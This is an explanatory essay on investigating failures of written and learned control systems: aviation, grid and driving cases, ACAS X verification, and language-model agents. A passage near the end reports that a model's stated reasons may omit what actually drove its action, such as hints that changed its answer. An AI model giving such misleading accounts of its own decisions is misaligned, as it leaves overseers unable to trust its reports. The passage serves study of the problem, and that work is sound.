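exit, first try:     SITET    not in the airline's plan, rejected
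exit, second try:    ETRAT    not in the airline's plan, rejected
exit, third try:     DVL      in the airline's plan, accepted
```

The third candidate was Deauville in France. The airline's plan contained the code DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before reaching Britain. The software had therefore constructed a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that corrupt data would not reach air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same code on the same plan and also disconnected. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

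The engineers on duty knew at once that the software had stopped, but not that a single plan had stopped it. According to the investigation by NATS, the software's basic log entry recorded the shutdown without identifying the plan. A separate program that supplied the plans kept this one at the front of its queue because it had never received confirmation that the plan had gone through. Whenever staff reconnected the software, this program sent the same plan and the software shut down again. Staff had set up another queue to hold back new plans and believed that no data were reaching the software, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for more complex faults.

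The failure began at 08:32. Engineers on site tried a restart at 08:59 and telephoned an on-call specialist at 09:06, who eventually had to drive in and arrived at 11:47. At 11:53 they contacted the company's own expert on the system, who didn't recognise the error message and called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39. The supplier's engineers had built both programs and knew how they interacted, and within 20 minutes they had told staff how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Part of the remaining delay occurred because the server that came up first did not hold the password database, so it could not verify the specialist's correct password.

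The engineers got the system running before they knew why the flight plan had stopped it. The NATS investigation later found a seemingly complete explanation. A NATS design document had covered duplicate waypoints, but the supplier's programmers missed that part when they wrote the code in 2018. Not all of the document's detailed steps had become formal requirements, so a reviewer who checked the code only against the requirements could have missed the gap too.

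In June 2024, ten months after the failure, an engineer at NATS rebuilt the original 2018 system in a simulator and gave it the same plan. Unexpectedly, the system set the plan aside for manual handling and kept running. The supplier then found that the 2018 code had lacked the check for duplicates but had a separate check for impossible routes, which a major rewrite in 2021 had dropped. The panel had already completed its final report and had to add a correction. Neither the correction nor NATS's own update explains why the check was dropped.

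The revised history did not change the repair. The new software no longer looks for an exit point in the part of the route before the entry point, so anyone reading the code can see that an earlier waypoint with the same identifier will not cause the same failure again. NATS installed the repair three weeks after the failure. The repair does not cover every other kind of unexpected flight plan, and the CAA said it would work with NATS to ensure that the software keeps running after errors that nobody has specified.

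### Explaining the algorithm but not the trigger

Investigators can also find a reliable repair without finding everything that led to the accident. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight-control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The movement threw most people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

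The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to complete its investigation. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the movement to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had three units that supplied this reading. The computers normally averaged the first two and used the third as a check. If one of the first two differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a stored value instead. This dealt with a single false spike, but not with two spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart:

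```
0.0 s    first spike: the computers switch to the stored value
1.2 s    the stored value expires as the second spike arrives,
         and the false reading enters the calculation
```

The ATSB could therefore say which part of the code had acted and why. Airbus had designed the rule in the early 1990s to handle false readings, but had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit in its reviews, safety assessment and tests. In more than 28 million flight hours, this was the only time the flaw had affected an aircraft's path.

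The investigators learned less about the faulty unit itself. Its processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, for example by labelling an altitude as an angle, but they could not determine exactly how this happened. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and radio interference, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell whether one had. Only three such failures were known in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit.

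Airbus could still prevent a repeat of the accident because its engineers understood the rule that had let the spikes through. According to the separate safety notice from the ATSB (2011), the redesigned algorithm is not affected by wrong data from any one of the three units, whatever makes that unit fail.

### When nobody kept the records

These investigators all had good records of what their systems had done, but the inquiry into the blackout that cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 did not. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel that grew to 49 members. The panel's first report alone drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

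The blackout was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. Power plants have written protection rules that disconnect them when the voltage at their connection gets too high. Some of the plants in Spain had also been helping to hold the voltage down, so when they disconnected it rose further and others followed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) identifies three large losses before the collapse:

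| Time | Place | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

The first loss occurred because protection against high voltage disconnected a transformer. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the panel's first report gave no cause for the second loss or for most of the third. The 472-page final report, published in March 2026, still left some of the disconnections unexplained. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the report's explanation that some plants had made no fault recordings, or that their recordings were missing. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) adds that the panel received data from Portugal and France promptly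 but had more trouble collecting data in Spain.

Some recordings also had inaccurate timestamps. Two of the disconnections in Badajoz were only 0.36 seconds apart. If two plants' clocks disagree by half a second, their records can show such events in the wrong order, and an investigator may mistake an effect for a cause.

A protection rule may be as simple as "disconnect above this voltage", but reading it will not show whether it was triggered at a given moment. The owners of the Virginia data centres could at least tell NERC which rule had disconnected the sites, but some Spanish owners had no record that would let them work this out.

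The panel nevertheless explained why the grid as a whole was vulnerable. Spain allowed voltages close to the level at which plants disconnect, many renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and operators had to manually switch some of the equipment that lowers voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* recommends changes to address each factor using existing technology. Better voltage control should reduce the risk even if nobody learns why a particular solar plant disconnected, but without that explanation the plant's owner cannot know whether its settings need correcting.

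### Investigations of learned driving systems

There are few comparable cases involving learned controllers in infrastructure, because few of these controllers operate equipment directly and most that do work within conventional limits. Automated cars provide better evidence. They combine learned components, which mainly recognise objects and predict their movements, with a good deal of hand-written code, and public authorities investigate their crashes.

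The best-documented case is still the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians away from a marked crossing. When it finally detected an emergency, a rule meant to guard against false alarms delayed braking for one second. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and criticised Uber's safety management.

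The inquiry established what the car did and which parts of the software were involved. It also explained why several of those parts worked as they did, but only where people had made the design decisions, as with the one-second delay. It did not explain why the recognition software kept changing its classification of the object it had detected. Uber could make useful repairs without that explanation. It removed the delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through the revised software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

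More recent official findings are less detailed. In May 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because it had driven some of them into chains, gates and similar barriers. The US road safety agency closed its inquiry that July, after the company updated the software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could pass school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded several more violations after Waymo said an earlier update had dealt with the problem. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

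The public descriptions of these two recalls cover the cars' behaviour, the software versions and the remedy. They don't establish whether a learned component was at fault or, if so, what in its training could have caused the fault. Waymo may know much more than it published, so the recalls are weak evidence about what an investigator with full access could find.

### Replaying a decision

Learned controllers have one advantage for an investigator. A network with frozen weights is a fixed calculation, so anyone who has the weights and the recorded inputs can repeat a decision exactly, then change the inputs to see what the controller would have done.

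Suppose the learned tank controller burns out its pump at three in the morning. The investigator enters the recorded measurements, then varies them one at a time:

| Level | Suction | Hour | Network's output | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 0.3 bar | 3 | +0.9 | On (as recorded) |
| 2.4 m | 1.0 bar | 3 | +0.9 | On |
| 2.4 m | 0.3 bar | 19 | −1.4 | Off |

Changing the suction did not change the network's output, but changing the hour did. A computer can try thousands of other input combinations in less than a second, so the investigator will soon know whether the network ignores suction for all inputs or only at night. GE's team needed eight weeks to reproduce its alarm program's failure because it depended on the timing of two processes. The tank network has no processes that could interfere with each other and no memory of earlier decisions.

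This advantage depends on good records, as the Iberian inquiry shows. The tank's controller takes three measurements every five minutes, so a year of its inputs amounts to only about 315,000 numbers. An automated car may have to store the output of several cameras and other sensors many times a second. If a network has memory, the investigator also needs its internal state at the time. The recording must contain exactly what the network received, since investigators would otherwise miss an error in the code that prepares the measurements. If an output was very close to zero, a different processor could round it differently and reverse the decision.

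Altered inputs can mislead too. Every combination in the table for the tank could occur in reality, but an investigator who edits a bicycle out of a camera image may leave traces that never appear in real images, and the network may respond to those traces instead of the missing bicycle. Altering a single temperature among the thousands of measurements from a chemical plant raises a similar difficulty, because a real change in that temperature would normally change many other readings.

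Investigators can also replay written code. The engineer at NATS did so with the 2018 software and corrected the official explanation. Simple written rules, like those for the tank, are as easy to replay as a network. Networks have the greatest advantage in replay over code that has many interacting processes and keeps state for a long time. The advantage shrinks when a network runs inside such code, as it does in a car.

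### Why the network learned to ignore suction

Replay shows exactly what the tank's controller did, and that the order came from the network rather than the code around it. It cannot show why the network ignores suction. An investigator who wants to know why a line of the written program exists can look for its author, a requirement or an old version. The network's 81 parameters have no authors, and its old versions would only show when the behaviour first appeared.

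The investigator has to examine the training instead. The cause could be a simulator that did not include low suction at night, a penalty B that was too small, low suction that occurred too rarely to affect the score, unlucky starting weights, or several of these.

Experiments can help to decide between them. The investigator could train the network ten times with different seeds in the original simulator and ten times in a corrected one, keeping everything else the same. Suppose six of the ten networks from the original simulator ignore suction, and none from the corrected one do. The gap in the simulator is then very probably an important cause. But four networks learned to respond to suction despite the gap, so it doesn't fully explain why the installed network failed to. The rest of the explanation lies in the starting weights and the order of the examples, and even a full replay of the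 training may not show how they led to the failure.

In the British flight-planning failure, by contrast, the missing checks fully explain why that plan stopped the software, since either check would have prevented the shutdown every time. The investigator of the tank network finds only a cause that made the fault more likely. Doctors and epidemiologists routinely work with such causes, and finding one can be enough to assign responsibility. If the developers never simulated low suction at night, they made a mistake, and records of the training data would show it.

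Experiments of this kind are easy to repeat for the tank. For a large model, they may take too many resources to repeat many times, and the investigator may have no short list of explanations to test. Written code can also lack an explanation. For example, nobody has publicly explained why the 2021 rewrite dropped a useful check. But programmers made that change and might remember or have recorded the reason, whereas nobody had a reason for giving an individual weight its value.

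### Retraining as a repair

A good explanation is useful mainly because it leads to a repair people can trust. The patch to the British software changed how it searches for an exit point, and a programmer can work out from the code which flight plans that affects. If investigators find that a network ignored suction because of its simulator, the obvious repair is to correct the simulator and retrain. They then have to establish that the new network has learned the right response and that retraining has not made its other responses worse.

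Ten successful training runs are weaker evidence than they may seem. If each run has a probability *p* of producing the fault, the chance that ten runs all avoid it is

```
(1 − p)^10
```

If *p* is 26 per cent, the chance of ten clean runs is still about 5 per cent. So ten clean runs cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that about one run in four would bring the fault back. The owner must therefore check the network that will be installed. For the tank, an assessor can prove that this network never pumps when suction reads under 0.5 bar. For that one fault, the repair is then as certain as a patch. If a network is too large for such a proof, the owner can only test the new version on many situations similar to the accident, and the car or pump may fail again if it meets a different version of the same problem.

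Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by leaving the network unchanged and adding a written rule after it that switches the pump off whenever suction is low. Like the new algorithm on the A330, this protects the equipment whatever the reason for the wrong signal. But it deals only with the danger the investigators have recognised. On nights with low suction, the network would still command the pump to fill the tank, the rule would switch the pump off, and the town could start the day with too little water.

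Patches to written code can also fail, and an edit can have effects far from the edited lines. Repairing a learned controller therefore differs from repairing written code in degree, and how much it differs depends heavily on the size of the network. Explaining the accident differs more fundamentally, because nobody chose the particular learned response that caused it.

| Case | What did it do? | Which part? | Why was it so? | What would prevent a repeat? |
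|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm fault, 2003 | Known | Found after eight weeks | Programming error of unknown origin | Patch |
| UK flight plans, 2023 | Known | Found within days | Two missing checks, one found ten months later | Patch for this fault |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Known | Found | Known for the algorithm, not for the faulty unit | New algorithm |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Partly known | Unknown for some plants | Known for the grid, not for every plant | Better voltage control and other changes |
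| Tempe crash, 2018 | Known | Found | Known for written rules, not for the changing labels | New rules, tested by replay |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Known | Not public | Not public | Software update, after an earlier one fell short |
| Learned tank controller (invented) | Known exactly | The network, but no single unit | Probable causes in training | Retraining with a proof, or a fixed limit |

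## Controllers that are neither plainly written nor plainly learned

A working neural network differs from the tank's three-line program in three ways: it learned its responses, it is far larger, and no person chose any single response. Some real controllers have only one or two of these features, so they can help show which feature produces each of the four claimed differences. The most useful example comes from aviation, where engineers have stored nearly the same decisions in several forms.

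### From written rules to a computed table

Large airliners must carry TCAS II, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. People wrote its logic as rules. In simplified form, the main one is:

```
IF   time until closest approach < T
AND  the aircraft are, or soon will be, too close in height
THEN advise a climb or a descent
```

T ranges from 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude. An engineer can trace, divide and edit rules like this much like those in the tank program. But Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that TCAS II often raises false alarms, which add to pilots' workload.

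The FAA has been developing a replacement, ACAS X, since 2008, according to FlightGlobal. Its designers did not write the responses. They wrote a model of how two aircraft may move and a list of costs: a near collision costs a great deal, and an unnecessary alert costs a little. A program then calculates the cost of each possible piece of advice *a* in each situation *s*:

```
cost(s, a) = immediate cost of a in s
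           + average, over the situations that may follow,
             of the lowest cost available in each
```

This method, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest and produces a table of costs. In flight, the computer looks up the entry nearest to the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises turns. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the full table for turns at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had cut it by a factor of 180 by removing entries where the values changed smoothly. The smaller table still took up more than 2 GB because it held 600 million numbers, one for each of five options (turn left or right, gently or sharply, or do nothing) in 120 million situations.

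Nobody chose those numbers individually, so the first claimed difference appears here without a neural network or trial and error. It can arise whenever an algorithm selects responses to meet a goal people have stated.

An investigator can still find reasons for the system's advice, even though no one wrote the table's entries. Each entry is the expected cost of one piece of advice in one situation. If the system advised a left turn, the investigator can compare its cost with that of a right turn, then trace the likely outcomes through the model to see why the costs differ. The table also doesn't depend on random starting weights, so the same model and costs always produce the same table.

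The third claimed difference, that updates can have distant effects, also appears in the table. Each entry depends on the entries for situations that may follow, so a change to one cost can spread through the table. Julian and colleagues describe an exception, a penalty for ending an alert while the two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty applies only if an alert is already in force and cannot recur once the alert ends, so it does not spread, and engineers can subtract it from the table and add it back later.

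The designers also revised the table because it too often cancelled an alert and then issued another. In simulations, the system reversed the direction of its advice in 0.7 per cent of encounters with the old table and 2.7 per cent with the new one. The two sets of simulated encounters were different, so the revision may not explain the whole increase.

Regulators have begun to accept the table-based system. EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed allowing ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in European airspace, and FlightGlobal reports that European law now permits it. The European ATM Master Plan set the end of 2025 for its first operation and the end of 2035 for full operation. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to draw up a roadmap for widespread adoption. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) concerns a draft standard for another version, ACAS Xr.

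ACAS Xa advises only climbs and descents, and simple compression was enough for an early version of its tables. The tables for turns were still too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers tried neural networks.

### The same decisions as a network and as code

Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table's costs. It took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, and its advice differed from the table's in 2 per cent of situations. Running it was 50 times slower than looking up the table. They therefore replaced it with 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft would reach similar heights.

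In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks did about as well as the table. Near collisions occurred in 1.45 encounters per 10,000 with the networks, compared with 1.47 with the table. Reversals were more common with the networks (3.1 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent).

The table and the networks give mostly the same advice, and in both, an algorithm rather than a person chose the individual responses. But an engineer can correct one entry in the table without affecting any other, whereas a network uses the same weights for different situations. When Julian and colleagues removed 60 per cent of the large network's connections, starting with the weakest, its error rate doubled and the changes were scattered across the whole policy. The second claimed difference therefore depends here on how engineers store the decisions.

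Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tried a third form, the binary decision diagram. This is a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions that stores each repeated branch only once. Their diagrams exactly reproduce the advice in five large ACAS Xu tables. Each table takes up 944 MB, while the diagrams take up about 12 MB in total. Written as a program, the diagrams come to about 1.5 million lines of C code.

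Søgaard argued that a million if-else statements would be opaque whoever wrote them, and this program is a real example. It contains no neural network, but its size alone makes it opaque to a human reader. Reading it once at 200 lines an hour would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

A computer can nevertheless answer exact questions about the whole program. To check that the system never advises a left turn in certain situations, the computer finds the overlap between the diagram for left turns and a diagram of those situations. If there is no overlap, the rule holds everywhere in the table. Otherwise, the overlap is the set of exceptions.

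The program keeps only the best advice from the table and discards the costs, so it cannot weigh the threats from several aircraft at once, as ACAS Xu must. The table also explains a decision better than the code does, because an investigator who has only the code cannot tell whether a left turn was much better than a right turn or barely better.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the small networks with their tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where no manoeuvre was needed, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where one was needed, which matter most. Part of the disagreement may arise because the networks learned from a different version of the tables. The five tables cover about 450 million situations, while the table that Julian and colleagues describe covers 120 million.

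### What researchers have proved about the networks

The 45 networks became a standard test for methods of verifying neural controllers. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that either proves a property for every input in a range or finds an input that breaks it. It tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on just one:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| "Do nothing" scores well enough when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
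| "Do nothing" is never the worst option in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| The system always advises a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Advice is consistent in a particular region (six properties, one network each) | Four proved, one false, one undecided |

The 35 failures were acceptable because the system is strongly biased towards repeating its previous advice. The one false result in the last row was a real fault, where a network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Some proofs were slow, and proving one property of a single network took 50 hours. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not absolutely certain.

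All these properties concern single decisions, but a sequence of reasonable decisions can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied whole flights. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advice and another aircraft that flew straight. They worked backwards from collisions to see whether the system's advice could have led to them from a safe distance, and usually found such a case in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path, and the network turned it back into that path.

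Bak and Tran could also suggest a cause for one collision. The networks receive the direction of the other aircraft as an angle between −180° and 180°. When that aircraft is directly behind the drone, a tiny movement can make the angle jump from one extreme to the other, and at that jump the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right one. People chose to express direction this way, so the probable cause was a design decision that an investigator could find and question.

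They did prove safety for a restricted version, which rounds its measurements before they reach the networks and flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, which *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024)

 introduces, is a method for proving that a controller stays safe over unlimited time. Applied to networks that advise climbs and descents, it exposed an unsafe reversal, in which a network that had advised a climb then advised a descent of at least 1,500 feet a minute.

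The reference tables themselves can also violate stated expectations. When Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties on their exact diagrams, four failed for at least one table. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2017, because some of the 2017 proofs covered only one network, and two of the four failed properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not store. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the written expectations should count as the correct description of the system, a question about requirements that arises even without a network.

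Christensen and colleagues treat the table as correct and pair a network with a list of its errors. They run the network on every situation in the table and, wherever its advice is wrong, store the table's advice in the list. In flight, the computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. The combined system therefore matches the table at every point, however the network works inside. For two simplified systems, networks that were right at least 97 per cent of the time made the network and list together between ten and a thousand times smaller than the table.

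The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than those in this test. The guarantee does not cover situations that fall between the listed ones. Christensen and colleagues also report that no existing verification tool for these networks is both complete and able to handle large problems. The networks remain research prototypes.

### Planning with a model and rules with degrees

Model predictive control also leaves individual actions to an algorithm, but it chooses them during operation. The controller uses a model of the plant to compare plans for the next few hours, carries out the first step of the best plan, then plans again with new measurements. For the tank, people would write:

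```
choose   pump on or off for each of the next 24 hours
to minimise   total cost of electricity
subject to    next level = level + 0.5 × (1 if pump on) − water used
              level between 2.0 and 4.0 m
              pump off whenever suction is under 0.5 bar
```

There are about 17 million possible plans, and a program called a solver searches for the cheapest one that stays within the limits. Suppose that plan starts the pump at three in the morning, when the level is 2.5 m, and cheap electricity ends at six. An engineer can find out why the pump starts at three, even though nobody chose that time. Starting at four would leave the tank half a metre lower at six, so the pump would have to run for another hour in the evening, when its 30 kWh would cost €12 instead of €3.

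Starting at two would have cost the same as starting at three, so the choice between them might depend only on how the solver searches. Apart from such ties, someone can calculate the reason for every action, even though nobody had that reason in mind. The goal, the model and the limits are separate parts, and raising the suction limit means editing one number. That edit may change the whole day's pumping schedule, so the third claimed difference appears in the controller's behaviour but not in its text.

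Fuzzy controllers go the other way, because people write every rule but not every response. Suppose one rule runs a variable-speed pump at 100 per cent when the level is "low", and another runs it at 20 per cent when the level is "high". At 2.6 m, the designer might count the level as 0.7 low and 0.3 high. The controller blends the rules:

```
speed = 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 20% = 76%
```

Although nobody chose the figure of 76 per cent, it can be checked by hand. The rules share terms, so changing the meaning of "low" affects every rule that uses the word. With five grades for each input, three inputs allow 125 combinations and six allow 15,625, so a large fuzzy controller can become hard to follow even if none of it is learned.

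### A learned rule that people can read

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows that learning does not have to produce a network. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. Google used it to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. AlphaEvolve tried rules in a simulator built from past workloads and arrived at this one:

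```
c = processor capacity the job needs / processor capacity free on the machine
m = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine

score = − (c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3, and one with 4 cores and 64 GB free scores about −4.9. The first machine scores higher because its free cores and memory are in the same proportion as the job's requirements. On the second, two such jobs would use up the cores and leave 48 GB of memory that no other job could use.

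Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind preferred it to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and people could read it, debug it, predict its behaviour and install it easily. These are the company's own figures and reasons, but anyone can check that the rule is readable.

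None of the four claimed differences is large here. A reader can say what each term does, change one term, and recalculate any past decision. The only available explanation for giving all four terms equal weight is that this version scored well on past workloads. A mistake would also do limited harm, since the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable.

Readable rules can also come from an existing network. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) trains a decision tree to imitate a learned scheduler for a computer cluster, then uses it to help designers set the reward. Like the rules that imitated medical networks, the tree explains the network only where the two make the same decision.

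A design can be readable and still be hard to understand. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can inspect every connection in such a circuit and test what it does, even if none of them would have thought of it.

### Control code written by language models

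Language models can also write a plant's control program. Makers of industrial controllers, including Siemens, now sell assistants that draft PLC code from a plain-language description. There is little public evidence of how much of this code runs in live plants, but the kind of opacity it brings is easy to see.

Suppose an engineer asks for a program that fills the tank and protects the pump. The model returns the familiar three rules and adds a fourth:

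```
IF time since last stop < 90 s THEN pump := OFF    (* prevents motor overheating *)
```

The rule is sensible, and an engineer can read it, test it and delete it without changing the other rules. If it keeps the pump off during an emergency, an investigator can find the rule in minutes. But nobody calculated the 90-second delay for this motor. The model may have produced the number because similar programs contain similar delays, and the comment beside it would look the same whether or not that was the reason.

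Asking the model to explain the 90 seconds may not help, because it can generate a plausible reason that played no part in producing the number. Naur thought a program died when the people who understood its design had left. A program that a model wrote and nobody studied could be dead in this sense from the start. The remedy is ordinary engineering work, in which someone looks up how often the motor can safely start and records the result as the reason for the rule.

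If the engineer changes one requirement and asks for a complete new program, the model may reorganise everything and alter a delay that nobody mentioned, just as retraining can change unrelated behaviour. Asking for a small edit and comparing the two versions line by line avoids most of that risk. The lack of an author therefore affects the first and fourth claimed differences, while the second and third depend mainly on how engineers use the tool.

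### Agents that give reasons

A language model can also make operating decisions itself, as an agent that reads measurements, plans and uses software tools. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) review proposals to run telecommunications networks with many AI components, including such agents. They write that earlier automation could carry out complex procedures, but that people had designed the reasoning behind them.

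Belter and Głąbowski are mainly concerned with conflicts between components. One component may raise capacity while another cuts energy use, and the service can get worse even when each action is reasonable on its own. Existing remedies in mobile networks are mostly written rules that block an action or undo it after performance has dropped. A simulated copy of the network can predict what an action will do, but not whether the action should be allowed. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and watching for changes that make those assumptions false. The design is preliminary, and they list testing it among the open problems.

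Unlike the tank network, agents can explain their actions in words. Suppose an agent that helps run a power grid disconnects a piece of equipment and writes that the voltage had reached 1.06 times its normal value. An operator would find this much more helpful than a column of weights. But the explanation is another output of the model and may not describe what caused the action. In experiments, researchers have added hints that changed a model's answer and found that its stated reasoning often didn't mention them.

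An investigator can test the explanation by replaying the decision with the voltage at 1.02. If the agent still disconnects the equipment, high voltage was not necessary for the action, even if the agent gave it as the reason. The replay requires the exact model, its instructions, everything it had read and any random choices it made. If the agent runs on an outside company's model, the owner may be unable to obtain these later.

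All four claimed differences are therefore present, at a much larger scale than in the tank network. A convincing explanation from the agent may also discourage people from looking further. The owner can reduce the problem by having the agent propose a written rule for people to check, instead of letting it decide case by case. Belter and Głąbowski also point to an older design called Simplex, in which a simple controller takes over when a more advanced one behaves unsafely. This protects the equipment even if the agent's reasons are false.

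### The legal line between AI and ordinary software

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from its inputs, how to generate outputs. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes systems that follow only rules defined by people. The Act might therefore seem to separate learned controllers from rule-based ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply this. They are not binding, and they require an assessment of each system. For most of the controllers described here, they contain passages that point both ways:

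| Controller | Points towards AI | Points away from AI |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Some systems built on experts' rules count as AI | People alone defined its fixed rules |
| Fuzzy controller | It draws conclusions from encoded expert knowledge | People alone defined its fixed rules |
| Model predictive control, ACAS X table | Search and optimisation methods count as AI | Some long-established optimisation methods do not |
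| Network that imitates the ACAS X table | Deep learning counts as AI | Learned approximations that speed up established optimisation do not |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | AI derived the rule | It works like a classical rule of thumb |
| PLC code from a language model | AI produced the rules | It only carries out fixed instructions |
| Language-model agent | It makes decisions with a learned model | Nothing obvious |

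The lawyers' blog Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025)

 criticised the draft version for lacking an obvious logic in its examples, and for magnifying the contradictions in recital 12. Two examples in the final text support the criticism. An early medical expert system counts as AI, although doctors supplied the knowledge behind its rules. A satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth does not, because it performs about as well as established methods.

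By that reasoning, the definition might cover the ACAS X table but not the network that imitates it, even though the network is harder to analyze. The definition determines which systems the Act can cover and was not meant to measure opacity. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

Whether a system meets the definition also depends on how people built it, which a reader cannot learn from the finished program. The tank's three rules are ordinary software if an engineer types them, but arguably an AI system if a language model produces the same rules, character for character.
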